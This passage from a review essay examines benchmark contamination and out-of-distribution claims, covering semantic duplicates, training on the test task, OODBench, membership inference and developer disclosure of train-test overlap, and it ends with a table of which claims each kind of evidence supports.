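The results for OOD queries were weaker. For MMLU, the density of the nearest segments did not predict the perplexity of the questions (p = 0.95), though the correct answers became slightly easier to predict as density rose. For OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with responses, density predicted the perplexity of the questions but not of the responses. Perplexity measures only how predictable the text is, so a model can assign low perplexity to a question and still answer it wrongly.

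### Similar text does not make a task easy

In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested the common assumption that models do better on tasks that resemble their pretraining data. The assumption held when they kept the task fixed and changed only the language. Pythia 6.9B sorted forum posts by topic more accurately in English than in translation, where the words are much rarer in the Pile, its pretraining data. Accuracy also tended to fall as they translated more of each post.

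The relationship disappeared across different tasks. The team compared three models' scores on the varied tasks in BIG-bench Lite with six measures of similarity based on word frequencies, embeddings and perplexity. No correlation was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The strongest, −0.67, was between Flan-T5 XL's scores and the difference in word-pair frequencies between each task and C4, the model's pretraining data. But this comparison leaves out the more than 1,800 other tasks that Flan-T5 had also trained on. Within each task, the questions Pythia answered correctly were no closer to their nearest document in the Pile than those it got wrong.

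In one of the team's examples, a model could easily tell whether a forum post was about bicycles or theoretical computer science. It did no better than guessing at whether a post was written before or after noon, although the posts were about as similar to the Pile as in the first task. A task could also be close to the training data by one measure of similarity and far from it by another.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues reply that the right measure can still explain much of the variation, and point out that they used shorter segments. They did not test whether segment length accounts for the difference. Yauney and colleagues say they have not disproved the similarity hypothesis. They suggest that pretraining models on text that varies in its similarity to a task might show whether similarity causes better performance.

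*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to example questions from a benchmark, kept the top 10% of the text and trained new models on it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on text similar to MMLU scored 53.0% on MMLU. One trained on text similar to Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scored 26.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. On Lambada, the first model scored 59.2% and the second 75.5%. Copies of test questions do not explain the gains. When the researchers targeted ten benchmarks together, removing documents that shared word sequences with the tests lowered the average score only from 62.5% to 62.3%.

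This result is compatible with Yauney and colleagues' findings. Training on text closer to a test can raise the score on that test, but similarity cannot predict which of two tests will be harder.

### The same problem in different words

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that pose the same problem as a test item in a different form. The two items share the same underlying logic, so learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. Training on such items is called "soft contamination".

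They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data for Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training sets. For each test problem, they took 100 candidates from each of five datasets, drawn from the 0.1% of items with the most similar embeddings. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate was a semantic duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the ones it flagged.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, and 76% of the problems in a test set from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, did too. Checking only the closest match for each Codeforces problem would have found duplicates for 28% of them.

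Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the pretraining data and the first judge missed some duplicates. But false alarms could also make the figures too high. A judge that wrongly flagged just 1% of unrelated pairs would have about a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100. This is not a serious problem for MBPP, because about 40% of sampled candidates were duplicates. The Codeforces figure is less certain. The first judge flagged none of the pairs that people had labelled unrelated, but the check included only 23 such pairs.

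The definition is also broad. In 63% of the confirmed Codeforces pairs, the two problems looked different but had the same algorithm as their solution. Only 15% were nearly verbatim and 10% were ordinary paraphrases. In one MBPP pair, the test problem is to find the stretch of a binary string in which zeros outnumber ones by the most, and the training problem is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The same program solves both if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1. But a programming test might reasonably measure the ability to notice this equivalence, so a model that solves the test problem after learning the training problem has done more than remember an answer.

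Standard filters miss nearly all of these pairs because they look for shared wording. A typical filter removes training text that shares 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues tried seven published methods and standard baselines, and none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All of them together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. The Olmo team had already filtered the data, so these pairs had escaped an earlier filter, and the same methods might catch more in raw data.

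Filtering had also failed to remove exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The developers had reported a score on ZebraLogic and have since corrected the error.

Developers can check for more than shared wording when the training set is small. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. Even a perfect check of this kind would miss training tasks that teach a model how to do a particular benchmark without duplicating any of its questions, because it only compares individual items.

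### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure that effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, the "seen" items, then tested it on the original items of both halves and on a related control benchmark. The model's score should rise only on the seen items if it has just memorised answers, but also on the control if it has learned something general. They call gains that extend to the unseen items but not to the control "shallow generalization".

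One benchmark was the set of murder mysteries in MuSR. Each is a long story generated from a logic tree, and the model has to identify which of two suspects is guilty. The most loosely related duplicates kept the answer and the reasoning it required, but changed the story and all the facts about the innocent suspect. The table gives accuracy in per cent. TrueDetective is the control for MuSR, and HumanEval, another set of Python problems, is the control for MBPP.

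| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, seen | MuSR, unseen | TrueDetective | MBPP, seen | MBPP, unseen | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar text without duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, the score rose by about 22 points on both halves, so the model learned how to solve this kind of mystery, not just the answers to particular ones. Text with similar embeddings but no duplicates had little effect, so the subject matter alone does not explain the gain. Part of the gain probably came from the worked solutions in the fine-tuning data, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. In a shorter run, scores were about 4 to 5 points lower with solutions by GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model.

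The MBPP results don't fit the definition of shallow generalization, because the semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points. On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised accuracy from 36.9% to 48.4% on the seen puzzles and 43.4% on the unseen ones. Reworded puzzles barely helped, and puzzles changed in three ways at once lowered the score to about 28%.

Here, an item counts as "unseen" if it was absent from this round of fine-tuning, even if the model saw it in earlier training. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the ZebraLogic puzzles, and its training data contained semantic duplicates of every MBPP test problem. MuSR is the cleanest test because the team found nothing like its mysteries in the post-training data or the pretraining sample.

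However, the control for MuSR, TrueDetective, is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test might be too hard to show a real improvement in reasoning. The control for ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions and has little to do with logic puzzles. The team acknowledges both problems and recommends controls on which the model starts well above chance. The evidence that gains are limited to MuSR is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they spread within it.

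### A realistic number of duplicates

Half a benchmark is an unusually large amount to train on, so the team also tested a smaller amount. About 40% of the candidates they sampled for MBPP were semantic duplicates, and these candidates came from the closest 0.1% of the data. Together, these figures imply about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training items for each test problem. The team added MuSR duplicates to ordinary fine-tuning data at this rate, replacing 500 of 10,000 examples with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. The table gives percentage accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten epochs.

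| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points on mysteries that the fine-tuning data did not contain in any form. For Olmo 3, the duplicates had made no difference after five epochs, and about half of the gap that appeared later arose because the model trained without them got worse.

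The rate is "natural" only in a limited sense, because it comes from simple Python exercises and the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR. It is also surprisingly high. If it applied to all 257 problems in MBPP's test set, and no training item matched more than one of them, about a tenth of the training data would be MBPP duplicates. The exercises are so basic that one item may well match several, but then the total share of duplicates would be lower than the 5% used in the MuSR experiment. The experiment shows that a modest share of duplicates can raise scores on held-out items, but not how much real contamination has raised any published score.

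### When a benchmark becomes a training distribution

The unseen MuSR mysteries are in-distribution for the fine-tuning data because the same procedure generated both halves and the team split them at random. This is true even though a search of the fine-tuning data would find no copy, paraphrase or semantic duplicate of them. Testing the model on these mysteries is like testing a classifier trained on ImageNet's training images on its held-out ones. In this sense, a benchmark becomes a training distribution of its own once a model has trained on enough of its items or close equivalents.

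How far that distribution extends is an empirical question. If training on some MuSR mysteries improves performance only on other MuSR mysteries, the model has learned the conventions of one benchmark. Training on MBPP duplicates also improved performance on HumanEval, so in that case the model learned something about short Python problems in general. Calling HumanEval out-of-distribution because it has a different name and different authors would be misleading.

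A model can also learn a benchmark's conventions without training on anything derived from its items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing the data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. They argue that this makes comparisons between models misleading, though they do not consider it malpractice.

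They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used for pretraining, c_e is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computing power. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After the team fine-tuned every model on the same multiple-choice or mathematics data, it fell to about half a point on both.

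The newer models probably had an advantage because they were better at multiple choice, rather than because their web data contained copies of the test questions. To check, the team presented two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, in two formats. The newer models had no significant advantage when models chose an answer by how probable each completion was, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions listed lettered options, as MMLU does. Memorised questions would have helped them in both formats.

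The evidence for mathematics is less clear. The fine-tuning data contained about 600,000 problems, enough to teach an older model some mathematics as well as the format of the test. Equal scores after fine-tuning show that training can close the gap, but they don't show that the gap was due only to familiarity with the task.

The same doubt applies to Wang and Heckel's *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026). They compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other teams had trained further to reason, which scored 27 points higher on average. They then gave all the models reinforcement learning, first on a single solved problem and then on the benchmark's own questions, where they rewarded whichever answer a model gave most often. The gap almost disappeared, and they conclude that much of it came from task familiarity. But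 the base model had now received training similar to what had improved some of the others. Models that had learned from the answers of a much stronger model kept an advantage, so familiarity did not explain the whole gap.

### Does nearness to the training data make a score invalid?

Pretraining is meant to cover as many subjects and tasks as possible, so it may seem odd to object when a test resembles the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers might aim to bring every common task into the training distribution, and that models could then be useful even if their generalisation were mostly shallow. But they argue that developers should say openly when training and test data are not separate. They add that filling the gaps between known examples, however well, may not be equivalent in practice to handling new kinds of problem.

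Whether it matters that training data is close to a benchmark depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. Suppose a company only needs a model to write short Python functions like those in MBPP. After training on semantic duplicates, Olmo 3 scored 55.1% on the seen problems and 53.6% on the unseen ones, so the company could use the contaminated score to estimate performance on new problems of the same kind. After training on exact copies, it scored 63.0% on the seen problems and 48.8% on the unseen ones, so the company would greatly overestimate that performance.

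MuSR is different because nobody needs a model to solve artificial murder mysteries. People care about the score as evidence of general reasoning, and in the experiment it rose by 22 points with no sign of improvement elsewhere. Calling a task in-distribution is a reasonable defence when the benchmark is a sample of the work people want done, but not when it stands in for a wider ability.

Choosing training text to match many benchmarks can still produce abilities that carry over to other tests. In a larger training run in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a model trained on text similar to 39 varied benchmarks averaged 65.0% on ten others, compared with 63.3% for unfiltered text and 64.8% for text chosen by a strong general-purpose filter. When the team instead chose text similar to those ten, the average rose to 66.5%, but the model scored 44.2% on the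 other 39, below the 46.3% from the general-purpose filter. The differences are small, but they support the idea that targeting many kinds of task improves general ability more than targeting a few popular tests.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, separate two claims that people often base on the same score. The first is how well a model works as it is, for which familiarity with the task is a real advantage. The second is the model's potential, or how well it could do after further training. To measure potential, they fine-tuned 61 models on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The model rankings then agreed much more closely across benchmarks, with the average Kendall's τ rising from 0.52 to 0.76.

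This is useful for choosing a model to fine-tune. It cannot show how a model would perform on a kind of task it has never been trained on, because the preparation makes every benchmark in-distribution for every model.

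## What can be said when the training data is secret?

Spiesberger and colleagues could look for duplicates of benchmark problems because the developers of Olmo 3 publish its training data. Most developers don't, so outsiders can't measure how close a test is to a model's training data. Researchers have instead studied models' mistakes, looked for traces of training in their outputs, asked developers to report overlaps between test and training data, and trained small models on data they control. None of these methods can show that a test is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model with secret training data, but they can support more limited claims.

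### Inferring the data from the mistakes

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, tested vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words. The training data of most leading models is secret, so the team could not collect images known to lie outside it. Instead, they defined OOD by what a model has learned. An object in an image is OOD if it has little to do with the main subject or has an unusual form, such as a skateboard shaped like a cake. They reason that models learn mainly from descriptions of the main subject in its usual form, and so learn little about anything else in the picture.

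To find such objects, they used CLIP and BLIP-2, another model that can match images with text. The score S(x, c) measures how well image x matches the name of category c. For an object that is in the image, the team flags the pair of image and category if

S(x, c) < T or S(x, c) < max_{c′ ≠ c} S(x, c′),

where T is 0.05. The first condition catches weak matches, and the second catches objects whose name matches the image less well than some other category does. Pairs that both models flag form the hard subset, and pairs that only one of them flags form the simple subset. People then checked samples of the results.

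The images are everyday photographs from the COCO and LVIS collections and street scenes from the driving datasets nuScenes and Cityscapes. Each pair has two questions, such as "Does this image contain a book?" and "Does this image not contain a book?", so that a model cannot gain by always answering yes. The benchmark has about 40,000 questions, which make about 20,000 pairs, although the paper's abstract gives the number of pairs as 40,000.

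The team tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Unflagged pairs | Simple subset | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 89.1 | 64.4 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 Small | 84.8 | 63.0 | 60.7 |
| InternVL2 8B | 90.9 | 69.6 | 59.1 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
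| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |

Every model loses 21 to 34 points on the hard subset. This drop matters for uses such as driving, where overlooking a pedestrian is dangerous. It may or may not be related to the training distribution, depending on what the score measures.

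Lin and colleagues justify the score with a result about an ideal model of CLIP's kind. After perfect training, its raw score would be

f(x, c) = τ log [p(c|x) / p(c)] + b(x),

where p(c|x) is the probability of caption c for image x, p(c) is how common the caption is overall, τ is a constant and b(x) depends only on the image. Suppose that "lamp" appears in 1% of all captions and also in 1% of captions for living-room photographs. The logarithm is then zero for a living-room photograph with a lamp in the corner. It stays zero whether the training data contains a thousand such photographs or ten million, because the ratio does not depend on how common the image is. A weak match therefore means that people seeing the image would seldom mention the object, which can be true of the most ordinary pictures.

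The second condition makes this worse because only one category can have the highest score for an image. If a photograph shows a dog, a sofa and a lamp, the rule as written flags at least two of them, however typical they look.

### Do similar failures have the same cause?

To draw conclusions about models whose training data is secret, Lin and colleagues started with 50 open models whose published training data includes COCO. They used their rules to flag objects in COCO's training images, then searched all the text paired with those images in each model's training data for the objects' names. For 49 of the 50 models, they could say with 95% confidence that the text named the object in at most 5% of the flagged pairs. With a limit of 2%, they could say this for only 27 models. They then showed that the flagged pairs from COCO's validation images, which are in the benchmark, are statistically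 very similar to those from its training images. They also found that GPT-4o and Gemini lose about as much accuracy on the flagged pairs as open models do, and inferred that the pairs are OOD for these closed models too.

The first step is weaker evidence than it seems, because the open models had trained on these same images and the training text just didn't mention the object. The team did not check whether the models had also trained on other photographs with captions that named similar objects. The second step counts against the label, because new images that statistically match the training images are in-distribution under the traditional definition. For the open models, the COCO part of the benchmark is therefore the held-out part of a familiar dataset, with questions about objects that the training text left out.

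The inference to closed models works only if nothing else would make open and closed models fail alike. One other explanation is that the team selected pairs that CLIP and BLIP-2 scored poorly, and some of the tested models, including LLaVA-NeXT, use CLIP's image encoder. When the team replaced the scoring models with GroupViT and LiT, accuracy changed by at most about two points in the four models they tested. But GroupViT and LiT also learn by matching images with text, so they may have the same weaknesses.

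The other explanation is that small or partly hidden objects are hard to see, even if the training data contained many of them. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o and Gemini both answered no when asked whether a photograph of a baseball player contained sunglasses. When told to go through the image step by step, GPT-4o reported sunglasses on the player's cap, so it had learned what sunglasses look like. The same instruction raised the accuracy of Gemini and the two InternVL models by 9 to 10 points on the whole hard subset, although the other seven models gained little or did worse. An instruction cannot add anything to the training data, so some of these failures must have another cause.

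The test of similarity was also lenient. The team compared GPT-4o and Gemini with only two open models, InternVL2 and InternVL2.5, and based the tolerance on how much those two differed. GPT-4o lost about 5 to 6 points more accuracy than they did on average, but still counted as equivalent because the tolerance was 7 points. If the two open models had differed more, the tolerance would have been wider and a closed model could have passed even more easily.

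To address the objection that their flagged pairs are merely difficult, Lin and colleagues used an object detector to collect 2,641 "hard samples" from COCO, chosen because the detector was unsure of them. They then compared nine models on these and on the flagged pairs. Some models lost 6 points on the hard samples and others lost 33. Losses on the flagged pairs varied less, and the models that lost most on one set tended to lose least on the other. Only 206 of the 5,079 flagged COCO pairs (4%, misreported in the paper as 0.04%) were also hard samples.

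These results show that the flagged pairs are difficult in a different way from the detector's hard samples, but they don't show that the difference comes from the training data. The team defines blurred and partly hidden objects as in-distribution, so the distinction partly follows from its definitions. A better test would compare flagged and unflagged objects of the same size and visibility, which is possible because COCO's annotators outlined each object. If the flagged objects were still harder to recognise, size and visibility could not be the reason. The alignment score that Teterwak and colleagues used to sort images has the same weakness, since it also tends to be low when the labelled object is small.

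### Looking for traces of training in the outputs

A more direct approach, called membership inference, is to test whether a model treats a particular text as one it was trained on. Texts in the training data are "members" and all others are "non-members".

Most methods rely on the probabilities that a model gives to each token (a word or part of a word). Min-K%++, for example, computes

z_i = (log p(x_i | x_{<i}) − μ_i) / σ_i

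for each token x_i, given the tokens before it. Here μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over all the tokens that the model could have chosen at that point. The method then averages the lowest 20% of these values. A high average suggests that the text is a member, because a model should find few words surprising in a text it has trained on.

In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) tested twelve such methods under realistic conditions. They put Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million examples, preference training on 260,000 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 170,000 prompts. For each stage and each of four kinds of task, they held out 250 examples as non-members and picked 250 training examples as members. They report the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random member above a random non-member,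 which is 0.5 for guessing.

Min-K%++ did best, with an average AUC of 0.529. On general questions, it reached 0.618 after supervised fine-tuning but only 0.470 after reinforcement learning. The team suggests that supervised fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace because it directly raises the probability of a given answer.

Methods like these have looked much better in small experiments. When the team fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 examples, a related method, Min-K%, had an average AUC of 0.80, but this fell to 0.50 with 100,000 examples. Subtracting the score given by a second model that had not trained on the data raised the 0.50 to about 0.73, but at full scale the same correction added at most 0.02.

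With 100,000 examples, Min-K%++ detected fewer than 10% of those that were in the training data, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of those that were not. Suppose that a method detects exactly 10% at the same false alarm rate, and that a test question has a 50% prior probability of having been in the training data. A positive result would raise that probability to 67%, but a negative result would lower it only to 49%. A negative result is therefore almost no evidence that a model did not train on a test.

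### When members and non-members differ

A high AUC can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues took coding examples and general questions, none of which a model had trained on, and applied a method based on how predictable the text is. It separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.908. If the coding examples had been labelled "members", the method would have seemed excellent at detecting training data.

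The same thing can happen whenever the two groups come from different sources. A common shortcut is to treat documents published before a model's training cutoff as members and later ones as non-members. The later documents mention later dates and events, so a method can tell the groups apart without detecting any effect of training. To check for this, the team trained simple classifiers on the text alone, without access to the language model. The best of the nine classifiers for each task averaged an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.53, so the two groups in WildTrace were well matched. The best detection method with access to the model scored about the same.

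The user of such a method also has to choose a threshold. In the easier experiment with 10,000 training examples, the team set thresholds for coding using 50 known members and 50 known non-members. Accuracy averaged 72% when these examples came from the coding task and 67% to 69% when they came from another task. Someone investigating a model with secret training data has no confirmed members from any task.

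Even a perfect method for detecting whether a model was trained on an example would not show whether a test is OOD. WildTrace, for example, draws its non-members from the same datasets as its members, so the non-members are in-distribution.

The findings come from one family of models and cover only post-training. Other kinds of evidence can be much stronger when they are available. If a model is given a dataset's name and the start of a test item and completes the item word for word, the item was very probably in its training data. But developers can train a model not to reveal such text, and a model may have learned from an item without being able to recite it.

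### What developers disclose

Developers can search their own training data for test material, so the simplest remedy is for them to publish what they find. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) counted how many did so among 30 developers. It examined each developer's main language model, using results released before September 2024. A model passed if its training data was public, or if the developer reported how much of each test appeared in the training data and clearly described how it measured this.

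Nine of the 30 models passed. Four of them had public training data: Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2. The developers of the other five, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra and Apple's models, had published an analysis or described how they filtered the data. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro failed because the description of the method was too vague, and the other 20 had no analysis. The count is more than two years old, and newer models have replaced most of those it covers.

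Passing required little, because the team did not judge how good each developer's method was. GPT-4 passed, but it is also the paper's main example of a misleading claim. OpenAI had reported strong results on programming problems from Codeforces and said there was no contamination. An outside user later found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. The newer problems may have been harder, but such a sharp change strongly suggests that the older problems were in the training data.

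Even an accurate report of zero overlap would not show that a test is out-of-distribution (OOD), because searches for shared wording miss nearly all semantic duplicates. Public training data is far more useful than such a report because anyone can measure its similarity to the test, count related items or check the developer's figures.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary is meant to be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, for instance a list of the main datasets with a description of other sources. Such a list could show that a model trained on Wikipedia, and so that a test built from Wikipedia articles comes from a familiar source. But to judge how a particular test set relates to the training data, we would also need to know whether its questions were in the data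 and how many similar questions were, which the list could not show.

Test makers can also take precautions, though these guard only against copies of the test in the training data. If they write the questions after a model's training data was collected, the data cannot contain copies. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out that this protection expires when developers train new models on more recent data. Keeping a test private protects it for longer, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs it. Some test makers add a unique string of characters, called a canary string, so that developers can find the test in their data and remove it. If a model can produce the string, its training data probably included the test, although the string may also have appeared elsewhere.

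### Training a small model on known data

Researchers who need to be sure that an input is OOD can choose the training data themselves. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They then tested it on stories with typos in, for example, one word in five or every word. Each changed word had one typo and kept its length.

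GPT-4 rarely misspells words, so the training stories should contain practically no typos. The model also reads one character at a time, so the typo is the only change to its input. Most language models read whole words or parts of words, and a typo can change how they divide a word, which would be a second difference from normal text. The team did not report searching the training stories for typos, but the dataset is public, so anyone could check.

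To see how the model processed the typos, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal activity as a combination of features. If x is the activity for one character, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz,

where z lists the strengths of 4,096 possible features, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W, b and D to make x̂ close to x while keeping the total strength of the features low, so only a few are active at once. The number of different features active over a story rose steadily with the number of typos. When every word had a typo, it was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

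The team also combined two signs of unfamiliar input into one score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ_i z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i),

where s is the typical reconstruction error in training and p_i is how often feature i was active in training. The first part is high when the autoencoder reconstructs the activity badly, and the second when rare features are active. The average rose from 527.9 for clean text to 568.7 when half the words had typos. With typos in a fifth of the words, many stories still scored within the normal range, so the score cannot reliably classify a single story even in this controlled setting.

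This control makes the experiment less realistic, since the model was trained only on simple stories. Suresh and colleagues also tested larger models by adding the same typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. They call these inputs OOD too, but this is what Hupkes and colleagues call an assumed shift, because the team could not check how many typos were in these models' training data, and the web is full of them. A typo can also remove information that a question needs, which would make the question harder for any model.

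More features were also active in Llama, but this does not show that the text differed from Llama's training data. The autoencoder was trained on Llama's activity while the model processed a collection of chat conversations rather than that data, so an unusual pattern of features shows only that a text differs from those conversations. The team had no access to the internal activity of GPT-4o mini or GPT-5-thinking-nano.

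Open models such as Olmo 3 are large enough for realistic tasks, and researchers can search their training data. But a test that is OOD for Olmo 3 is not necessarily OOD for a closed model, which may have trained on very different text.

### Wording that the evidence supports

The table gives examples of claims that each kind of evidence would support, and of stronger claims that it would not.

| Evidence | Supported | Not supported |
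|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models miss the same objects | "GPT-4o often misses objects that CLIP and BLIP-2 match poorly with the image." | "These objects are OOD for GPT-4o." |
| A membership test finds nothing | "This method found no trace of training on the test, but it often misses such traces." | "The model did not train on the test." |
| The model recites a test item | "This item was probably in the training data." | "The model's score comes entirely from memory." |
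| The developer reports no overlap | "The developer searched for shared 13-word sequences and found none." | "The test is unlike the training data." |
| The test is newer than the training data | "The training data cannot contain copies of these questions." | "These questions are of a new kind." |
| The developer lists its sources | "The model trained on text from Wikipedia, the source of this test." | "The model trained on these questions." |
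| A small model trained on known data fails | "Typos are OOD for a model trained only on TinyStories." | "Typos are OOD for Llama 3.1." |

If there is no such evidence, the accurate label is "unknown", which is what Belotti and colleagues wrote beside GPT-4o's results.
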